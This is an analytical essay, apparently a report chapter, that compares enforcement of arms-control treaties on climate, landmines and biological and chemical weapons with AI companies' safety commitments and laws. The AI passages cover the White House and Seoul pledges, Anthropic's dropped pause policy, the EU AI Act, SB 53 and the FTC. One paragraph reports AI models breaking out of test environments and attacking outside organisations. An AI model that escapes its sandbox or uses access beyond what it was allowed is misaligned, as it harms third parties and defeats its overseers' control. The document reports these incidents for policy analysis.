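The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of richer countries but imposed no trade penalty on those that stayed out. The United States signed but never ratified it. China and India joined without emissions limits. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30 per cent penalty, but it could avoid this by refusing a new target or leaving the treaty. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, gave notice in 2011 and left a year later without penalty.

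All 36 countries that remained bound by their emissions targets for 2008 to 2012 met them, some by buying credits from others, but world emissions kept rising. The countries succeeded partly because industry in the former Soviet bloc had collapsed in the 1990s, as in Raustiala's example.

Barrett thinks Kyoto failed because it enforced neither participation nor compliance, but he doesn't think negotiators could simply have copied the Montreal Protocol's trade limits. Almost everything a country exports takes energy to make, so restrictions broad enough to matter would disrupt much of world trade and hurt the countries that imposed them. Countries outside the treaty might therefore not believe the threat.

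### When one refuser draws others out

The landmine ban also has no penalty for outsiders, and the departure of five of Russia's neighbours shows how a state that refuses to join can lead members to leave. Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine since its invasion in 2022. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving the treaty, and two weeks later Finland announced that it also planned to leave.

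Acting together probably made leaving easier for the five countries, since critics could not single out one small country for abandoning the mine ban. But fear of Russia may be enough to explain all five decisions. Polish mines do not threaten Lithuania, for example, so one neighbour's departure gave the next no new military reason to leave.

About 160 countries remain in the treaty, and most of them are far from Russia. Norway, which borders Russia, has decided to stay.

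## How have the bans on biological and chemical weapons held up?

Nearly every country has joined both the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Each bans a whole class of weapons, including their possession. Only the chemical treaty has inspectors, so comparing the two is a rough test of what inspection adds. The test is rough because governments valued the two kinds of weapons differently, and one kind is much easier to inspect for. Members committed the worst breaches of both treaties.

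### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids members to develop, produce or keep germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful purpose. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where a veto can block action. The convention's only permanent staff are a few people in Geneva who organise meetings and collect members' voluntary reports.

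Negotiators could accept such a weak treaty partly because biological weapons seemed to be of little use. President Nixon gave up America's in November 1969, more than two years before the treaty opened for signature. His advisers thought germs were too slow and unpredictable for the battlefield, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The treaty therefore had little depth, in Downs's sense, for the United States.

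The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and then broke it on a very large scale. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian organisation, to work alongside its military laboratories, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Some of them thought they were only matching an American programme. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured American sites in December 1991 during an exchange of visits. Inspections might have reassured such officials earlier, though we can't tell whether that would have changed Soviet policy.

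In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, and the Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat. It repeated this account throughout the 1980s and sent doctors to present it to American audiences. Livestock do catch anthrax, and some respected American scientists found the account plausible. The treaty gave nobody the right to visit the city and check.

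Western governments learned how large the programme was in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The British and American governments kept their complaints to Gorbachev private because they wanted his cooperation on other matters, much as Iklé had predicted. British and American experts visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and left convinced that the work was offensive, although their hosts denied it. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been Sverdlovsk's party chief in 1979, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues then investigated in Sverdlovsk and showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of a military laboratory on a single day.

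It took thirteen years, a defector and the collapse of the Soviet Union to settle what had happened in Sverdlovsk. Even then, Russia never let foreigners into its main military biological laboratories. The US State Department has concluded in recent years that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

The lack of inspectors also makes it hard to clear an innocent state. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft. Treaty members met to consider the charge but reached no definite conclusion. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of supporting biological weapons work in Ukraine and asked the Security Council to investigate. Only Russia and China voted in favour. Most governments didn't believe the accusation, but no neutral body had the authority to inspect the laboratories and report what it found.

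### Why the talks failed in 2001, and where they stand

Members began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. By 2001 the chairman had a compromise text under which states would declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected it that July. American officials argued that it would expose biodefence secrets and drug companies' commercial secrets without catching determined cheats. Other governments also objected, particularly over export controls, but the American refusal ended the talks.

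This is the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, and it is especially severe for biological weapons. The Carnegie Endowment's *Strengthening Enforcement* points out that any pharmaceutical plant could be used to make them. A state also doesn't need a large stockpile, so inspectors could miss a programme while learning a great deal about legitimate research. Supporters of the protocol replied, fairly, that it only had to make cheating riskier. But the American fear of exposure was probably genuine too. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects that some arms control experts thought came close to breaking the treaty.

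The members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. After the group's August 2026 session, they had formally or informally agreed on about 93.5 per cent of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But the group works by consensus, and members can withdraw their agreement to any paragraph if the whole report fails. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned wording about whether verification arrangements might be legally binding. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains that members also disagree about exports, because some want easier access to biological materials and technology while others insist on their right to refuse sales.

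The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without a deal the process "risks imploding". Even a deal would not bring inspectors, because on verification the draft would mainly create another group to discuss possible arrangements. CBW Events reports that some delegates were already wondering whether a different forum might work better. Its author, Richard Guthrie, suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of these weapons.

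### A ban with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to declare their chemical weapons and the plants that made them, and to destroy both under observation. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about 500 staff in The Hague, checks that they do. Its inspectors also routinely visit civilian chemical plants. A member that suspects another can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site at short notice, but no member has ever done so.

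Eight countries declared stocks of chemical weapons, totalling 72,304 tonnes. Russia had the most, about 40,000 tonnes, and finished destroying them in 2017. The United States destroyed the last of its stocks in July 2023, which completed the destruction of all declared stocks worldwide. Both countries had missed the original deadline of 2007 and an extended one of 2012. The other members settled for more frequent reports and visits. This was sensible because both countries were plainly trying to comply and the work was slow, dangerous and expensive.

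The treaty deserves only part of the credit for the destruction of the 72,304 tonnes. In 1985 Congress had already ordered the army to destroy most of its ageing chemical weapons, though the army also planned to build new ones. It stopped producing these in 1990 under an agreement with the Soviet Union that predated the treaty. Chemical weapons had also lost much of their value in a war between major powers, because modern troops have masks and protective suits. But the treaty committed both countries to destroying all their chemical weapons, and inspectors gave each side good evidence that the other was doing so. Nobody has comparable evidence about what happened to the Soviet Union's biological weapons.

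### Syria cheats under inspection

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. The United States threatened airstrikes, then agreed with Russia on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Syria joined the treaty that September. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which left the country in 2014 for destruction abroad. Inspectors also confirmed the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared.

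The attacks continued. Syrian forces used sarin in Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and a chlorine gas attack followed in Douma in 2018. Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026) notes that the United States responded with airstrikes both times. Chlorine posed a particular problem because countries need it for ordinary purposes such as treating water and can't give it up.

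Inspectors had doubted Syria's declaration since 2014 but could not force the government to correct it. A joint UN and OPCW team blamed Syrian forces for several attacks, but its mandate ended in 2017 after Russia vetoed its renewal. Members of the OPCW then voted to let the organisation itself identify those responsible. In 2020 its investigators found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on Latamenah in March 2017. The OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities used for those attacks, but Syria declared neither.

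In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote and to hold office in the organisation. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Votes to Suspend Syria's Rights* reports a vote of 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. Syria, Russia, China and Iran were among the 15, so the motion would have failed under the consensus rule used in the biological weapons talks. The organisation had never punished a member in this way before, but the suspension was unlikely to change the behaviour of a government that had survived two rounds of American airstrikes. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the penalty "largely symbolic".

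After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in and gave them boxes of documents. By the time Assad fell, the inspectors had raised 26 questions about Syria's declaration and settled only seven. Assad's government had declared 26 locations linked to chemical weapons, and the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that more than 100 others may have been involved. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. In August they watched 42 aerial bombs being destroyed, the first chemical munitions they had seen destroyed in Syria since 2014. Syria has also declared another production facility since the May discovery, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026).

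The OPCW returned Syria's voting rights by consensus in July 2026. The original decision required Syria to declare everything and resolve every open question first. In November 2025 members relaxed this by letting the executive council consider partial progress. As of late May 2026, Syria had completed none of the original measures. The members had good reason to be flexible, since the new government had not committed the attacks and they wanted to encourage its cooperation. Still, Syria regained its rights because Assad's government fell, and there is little sign that losing them had changed his behaviour.

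Russia may be a second case of cheating under inspection. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports that Britain linked them to the 2018 nerve-agent attack on a former Russian spy in England and to the death of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024. Russia denies involvement in both. If Britain is right, Russia kept a chemical weapons capability after inspectors confirmed that it had destroyed everything it declared.

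### How much did inspection add?

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about members | Voluntary reports and national intelligence | Compulsory declarations and inspections |
| Worst known breach by a member | The Soviet programme | Syria's repeated attacks |
| First outside suspicion | Soon after the 1979 outbreak | Within a year of joining |
| What revealed most of the truth | A defector, then a new government | Investigators, then a new government |
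| Main response | Private pressure | Airstrikes and loss of voting rights |

Inspection clearly helped remove large stocks of chemical weapons. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes that it might otherwise have used, though the threat of force, not the treaty, made it agree to do so. Inspectors also built an official record of who had used chemical weapons, which governments could cite without revealing their own intelligence. They kept a list of unanswered questions for a decade, so they knew where to start when a cooperative government took over in Syria.

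Inspectors were much less able to find what a hostile government chose to hide. A high percentage of verified destruction can therefore be misleading. If a state with 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons declares 99 per cent of them, inspectors can verify the destruction of every declared tonne and 13 tonnes will remain. That amount matters little in a war between large armies, but it can kill many unprotected civilians. Challenge inspections might have exposed more, but a member state had to request one, and Syria could have delayed or obstructed the visit.

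Inspection explains only part of the difference between the two treaties. Governments accepted inspectors for chemical weapons partly because inspection looked feasible, since military stocks were large and the plants that made them were fairly distinctive. Biotechnology, by contrast, falls in Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone". The chemical treaty also came at the end of the cold war, when Russia and the United States were unusually willing to open up to each other.

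Iraq offers some evidence that inspectors can uncover a biological programme if they have enough power. In July 1995 it admitted producing biological weapons after UN inspectors confronted it with evidence from its purchases abroad. It admitted more after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected the next month. But those inspectors worked under Security Council orders in a country that had just lost a war, and no government is likely to accept the same terms voluntarily.

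The usefulness of each weapon explains much of the rest. Assad's government was fighting for survival against people who mostly had no masks, and it kept using chemical weapons despite inspections, airstrikes and near-universal condemnation. Few governments have seen a comparable use for germs, which act slowly and may spread to the attacker's own side. CBW Events credits the biological treaty with a major part in keeping such weapons from becoming widespread. That may be right, but many states would have avoided them anyway, and nobody has found a way to separate the treaty's effect from that reluctance.

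The Soviet case also shows that a refuser does not always gain much from the restraint of others. The Soviet Union cheated for well over a decade after the United States had given up its biological weapons, but it gained no obvious advantage because the United States relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence. This made restraining alone, the worst result in the arms dilemma, much less harmful. A country without nuclear weapons or a powerful ally might have been in more danger.

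### Groups that sign nothing

Armed groups can't join either treaty, but dozens have signed a separate pledge not to use anti-personnel mines, run by the Swiss organisation Geneva Call. Such pledges may work with a rebel movement that wants foreign recognition or hopes to govern one day, but a group that wants to cause mass death has no reason to sign one.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, was such a group. On 20 March 1995 its members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The cult had killed people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto the year before, but the police first suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. Aum had money and trained scientists, and its legal protection as a religious organisation made the police cautious about investigating it.

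Japan had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 but had not yet ratified it, and had no specific law against making sarin. Parliament passed one a month after the attack. Japan had already banned biological weapons in 1982, when it joined the treaty against them. Aum tried to use those too, but failed for technical reasons, not because anyone enforced the ban. Once the police did act, they used powers that international inspectors lack, raiding the cult's buildings within two days of the attack and arresting its leader in May. Japan executed him and twelve followers in 2018.

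A dangerous individual may also work inside a government's defensive programme. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory had sent them. He killed himself before he could stand trial. A scientific review later found that the laboratory evidence alone did not prove where the anthrax came from. Inspections designed to find secret state programmes might not stop someone who works in a legal one.

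The UN Security Council tried to close the legal gap with Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004. The resolution bars states from helping armed groups or other private actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires states to pass and enforce laws against such activity, protect dangerous materials and control exports. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes these duties binding on every UN member, including those that never joined the weapons treaties. This is a large exception to the rule that states are bound only by what they accept, and some governments complained that the Council's fifteen members were making law for everyone else.

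Nearly all states have reported on their compliance, but many have lacked some of the required laws. Shortly before the resolution, only a minority of states had passed criminal laws of this kind, according to Matthew Meselson and Julian Robinson, whom the Carnegie Endowment quotes. By 2022, about 185 of the UN's 193 members had reported at least once on what they were doing to comply, though a report may simply describe what is missing. In the OPCW's surveys around 2020, only about three-fifths of members had laws covering all the basic requirements of the chemical treaty, and nearly a fifth had laws covering none of them. Some of the increase in legislation since 2004 may also be due to the chemical treaty rather than the resolution, since the treaty requires similar laws. There is much less information on whether police and customs officers enforce these laws.

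The Council set up a committee to follow progress and match states that need help with states that offer it, but the committee can't punish anyone. This suits governments, probably most of them, that want to comply but lack lawyers, laboratories or trained border guards. It does little about a government that protects an armed group, and nothing where the government has lost control. UN and OPCW investigators found that Islamic State used mustard gas in 2015 and 2016, when it held large parts of Syria and Iraq. Neither country's government could enforce its laws in those areas, and it took a war to drive the group out.

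Destroying a state's old weapons also keeps them away from such groups. Syria's ambassador to the UN, Ibrahim Olabi, gave this as a reason for his government's cooperation, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials*. But the country is still unstable. In March 2026 security threats forced the OPCW's staff to leave for several weeks, and the Syrian army has been investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo.

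## Have AI developers kept their promises, and do laws do better?

Like armed groups, AI developers can't join treaties. But nearly all of them are registered companies in countries with working courts, so governments can bind them by law. Since 2023 governments have often asked them for promises instead. The companies have public evidence that they kept about half of the promises in one important set, and Anthropic gave up a central promise of its own because it feared what its competitors would do. The European Union and California now have laws with penalties, but neither is publicly known to have fined a developer under them.

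### What the companies promised the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden administration about their most powerful models. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The promises included testing models for dangerous abilities, paying outsiders who found flaws, and guarding model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy to run a model without the developer's safeguards. The companies said they would keep the promises until regulations covering the same issues came into force. The White House set up no system for checking whether they did.

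Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies. They disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, partly because the promises were so vague, and the whole team then settled the disagreements.

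The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Promise, or part of one | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 100% |
| Label AI-made images and sound | 92% |
| Share information with other companies | 56% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
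| Protect model weights | 17% |
| Share information with the government | 13% |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0% |

Companies did best on promises that required little sacrifice. Reporting what a model can do, for example, also advertises it. The high score for labelling is misleading, because half the companies made no models that produce images or sound and mostly got the points automatically. The other half averaged 84 per cent.

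Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, which is worrying, although a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence of protection. A company may have good security but keep the details private so that thieves can't use them, and some of the signatories hardly develop models. Other scores were generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

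The scores also measure compliance, not whether the promises changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight about 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better, a selection effect that also complicates research on treaties. They recommend that companies report what they did to keep each promise, so that outsiders can tell whether the promise changed anything.

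### What the Seoul signatories published

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a more demanding set of promises, which twenty eventually signed. Each promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how it would keep its models below them, and publish these in a safety framework by a summit in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not reduce a risk enough.

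Publishing a document is easy to check, and many signatories didn't do it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories had published no framework by November 2025, nine months after the deadline. The eight included all three Chinese signatories (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI).

Twelve companies did publish frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated these on 65 weighted criteria, drawing on risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who inside the company is responsible. The frameworks scored low, which Stelling and colleagues accept may be natural in such a young field. But they also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether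 the company had kept them.

A company can therefore comply with the Seoul promises by publishing little of substance. It is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks, so *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that outside reviewers check. Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had already promised such reviews. A review can catch a company that ignores its framework, but it can't do much about a framework that demands too little.

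### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. The framework set out stricter safeguards for more dangerous levels of ability. Anthropic committed to pause if a model was about to reach a new level and the safeguards weren't ready. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic gave up the promise mainly because of competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training models while its competitors raced ahead. This is the position of a state in the arms dilemma that expects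 its rival to arm whatever it does. But Anthropic acknowledged that it was giving up the promise because it expected this situation to arise, not because it already had.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons for the change. It had expected to know when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, but often it didn't. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them didn't show that the risk was high, and more powerful models appeared before slower laboratory studies could finish. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they had moved slowly. Finally, one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. According to a RAND report, security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

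The old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI, point to an escape clause in a footnote. In the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. A later version let it do so if a rival was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The 2026 revision therefore mostly changed what Anthropic does by default.

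| Situation | Old policy, if safeguards are not ready | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until its safeguards are at least as good |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause, unless it uses the escape clause | No promise to pause |
| Anthropic can't tell what rivals are doing | Pause | Use its own judgement |

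Anthropic now promises restraint only if others show it too, much like the states in Kaplow's research that keep nuclear commitments as long as other members do. This can be sensible, but it requires good information about rivals, and AI companies have no inspectors to provide it. Anthropic expects that it often won't know enough to tell whether others are showing restraint.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and still promises an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its own procedures. It also added requirements to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a list of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than "hard commitments". By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy another four times.

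The change is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not reduce enough, since that promise has no exception for what rivals do. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text lets each company set its own thresholds, but if so, each company decides how strictly the promise binds it.

### The critics' reply

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later warmed to it. They thought Anthropic would probably not have paused anyway. The old policy also discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They preferred an honest explanation to a promise that the company would not keep. But they also thought that, under the old policy, releasing a model in breach of the promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny and perhaps regulation,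 and an actual pause would have shown governments that the danger was serious. Admitting to high risk in a report while carrying on is unlikely to have the same effect.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Mowshowitz treated the change as a breach of trust and asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would weaken their policies and use Anthropic as an excuse.

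On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the dropped commitment to pause as one of the Center's three main charges. The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible. There were more than 1,000 of them within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

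"Weakened" is accurate for future safeguards, but "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic published a long explanation on the day of the change. The more serious objection is that every developer can make Anthropic's argument. If each believes it is more careful than its rivals, all can justify carrying on, and nobody pauses even if they would all prefer to pause together. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

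The criticism didn't stop investors from buying more than $81 billion of Anthropic's shares. It may have affected the price or the company's recruitment, but an angry public statement is evidently a weak penalty for a company in its position.

### Restraint that went ahead at a cost

AI companies have sometimes accepted losses for the sake of safety. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The restraint was real but limited. Moonshot's previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the company gave up 9.5 points of a possible gain of 57.5.

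Moonshot was not among the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul promises, and the three that did had not published the frameworks they promised. Signing is therefore a poor guide to which companies will hold back. Moonshot also had a practical reason to act during training, because Kimi is an open-weight model. Anyone can download it and remove safeguards added later, and the company can't recall copies.

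*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange about Anthropic's record between the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin criticised, among other things, the dropped promise to pause, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a draft federal bill that would have overridden many state laws. In October 2026, Amodei responded by pointing to strict filters against biological weapons, the delayed release of the Mythos model, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and support for a California safety law when regulation was unpopular. He accepted that the company had made mistakes, but defended the change to its pause policy as necessary for flexibility.

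Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic had given up a good deal in many of Amodei's examples, though he thought other considerations had left it little choice in several of them. The examples show that a company can sometimes hold back despite competition. But in most of these cases Anthropic could hold back and still stay near the front of the industry, whereas a pause might have lost it that position. Amodei thinks Anthropic has far more influence on the rest of the industry when it is at the front, so he has a reason to refuse the sacrifice that the old promise might have required.

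### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act binds any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these rules. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, restrict a model's sale and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

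OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, that sets out one way to meet these duties. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the law and created legal uncertainty, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that refuses the code still has to obey the Act and must show by other means that it does. To avoid the Act, it would have to give up European customers. The EU can therefore put pressure on outsiders much as the Montreal Protocol did with its trade limits, provided that access to the European market is worth more to a developer than the cost of complying.

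Two accidents led to the first test of how the EU's AI rules would be enforced, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent questions to both companies in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. On 6 December the Commission was still studying the replies and had fined nobody.

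The Act may not cover the accidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers interviewed in October disagreed on this point. People familiar with the Commission's thinking said the accidents might still count as a failure to assess risks. This is the kind of problem the managerial school describes, since the companies disclosed the accidents themselves and the dispute is partly about what the rule means. Anthropic had blamed "misconfiguration" in a letter to Congress, rather than any misaligned goals in the model, but later walked the letter back.

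The maximum fine is large in absolute terms but small compared with what a developer might gain by breaking the rules. It is three per cent of a year's sales, or about 11 days' worth. If a safety measure would delay a new model and cost the developer five days' sales, the threat of the maximum fine outweighs that loss only if the chance of having to pay is above 45 per cent. If the measure would cost 20 days' sales, even a certain fine would not outweigh the loss. The power to restrict sales is a stronger threat, because it could cost the company its European revenue for as long as the restriction lasts. But a restriction would also take the model away from European businesses, so the Commission may hesitate to impose one.

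### California and New York

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days, and not punish employees who raise safety concerns. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is less than an hour's revenue for a company with annual sales of $10 billion.

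Under SB 53, a company can break the law by violating its own published safety framework. In February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. No public penalty has followed. Vague commitments matter more once a law depends on them, because a prosecutor may be unable to prove that a company broke an ambiguous promise.

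New York's RAISE Act is similar. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it can't have produced any penalties yet.

If a law punishes a company for breaking its own framework, the company has a reason to promise less in it. Anthropic now has two documents, its voluntary policy and a separate "frontier compliance framework" for meeting its legal duties. Calvin complained that the second was weaker and had no binding provisions on models that the company uses only internally. Anthropic may have sound reasons for keeping the two apart, and Amodei again cited flexibility. But the result is what Downs and colleagues would expect, since a company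 under threat of punishment chooses commitments that are easier to keep. Lawmakers can avoid this by writing the minimum safeguards into the law, but then they have to decide what those safeguards should be.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no general federal law on the safety of advanced AI, but its consumer protection law already covers AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against almost any business that deceives consumers or treats them unfairly. In the summer of 2026 it began examining Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency later demanded testimony from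 Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models.

The FTC has imposed no penalty so far, and its enforcement process is slow. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, so it obtains an order forbidding the conduct, and the company faces large penalties if it breaks the order. Facebook agreed to such an order after the FTC accused it of misleading users about privacy, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order.

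This makes the FTC potentially useful against false safety claims, because it can act on them without a new law. But it can't require a company to make its models safe if the company never said they were and no existing rule covers the risk. A company that openly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did, is also harder to accuse of deception than one that secretly breaks it.

### The White House accord

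On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed a new set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which made the 2023 promises, did not sign. The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

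The accord at first had no deadlines. In early December a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, agreed a timetable with the companies. Each must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards will follow in January. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that there is no penalty for missing a deadline.

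The accord improves on the 2023 promises because outside auditors will examine each company's safety work, and the public can easily tell whether a company has hired one by a given date. But the companies choose and pay the auditors, who may not want to lose a client, and the auditors will start work before the common standards exist. Arms inspectors would have little authority if the inspected state hired them and they started work a month before the treaty set its limits.

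| Instrument | Who is bound | Who checks | Cost of a breach | Penalty so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House promises, 2023 | 16 companies that signed | Nobody officially | Bad publicity | None |
| Seoul promises, 2024 | 20 companies that signed | Nobody officially | Bad publicity | None |
| EU AI Act | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU | The Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and limits on sales | None |
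| California's SB 53 | Large developers | State agencies and the attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | None known |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developers | A new state office and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Not yet in force |
| FTC's existing powers | Almost any business in the United States | The FTC | An order, then large penalties for breaking it | None in this inquiry |
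| White House accord, 2026 | Six companies that signed | Auditors the companies hire, and a task force | Bad publicity | None |

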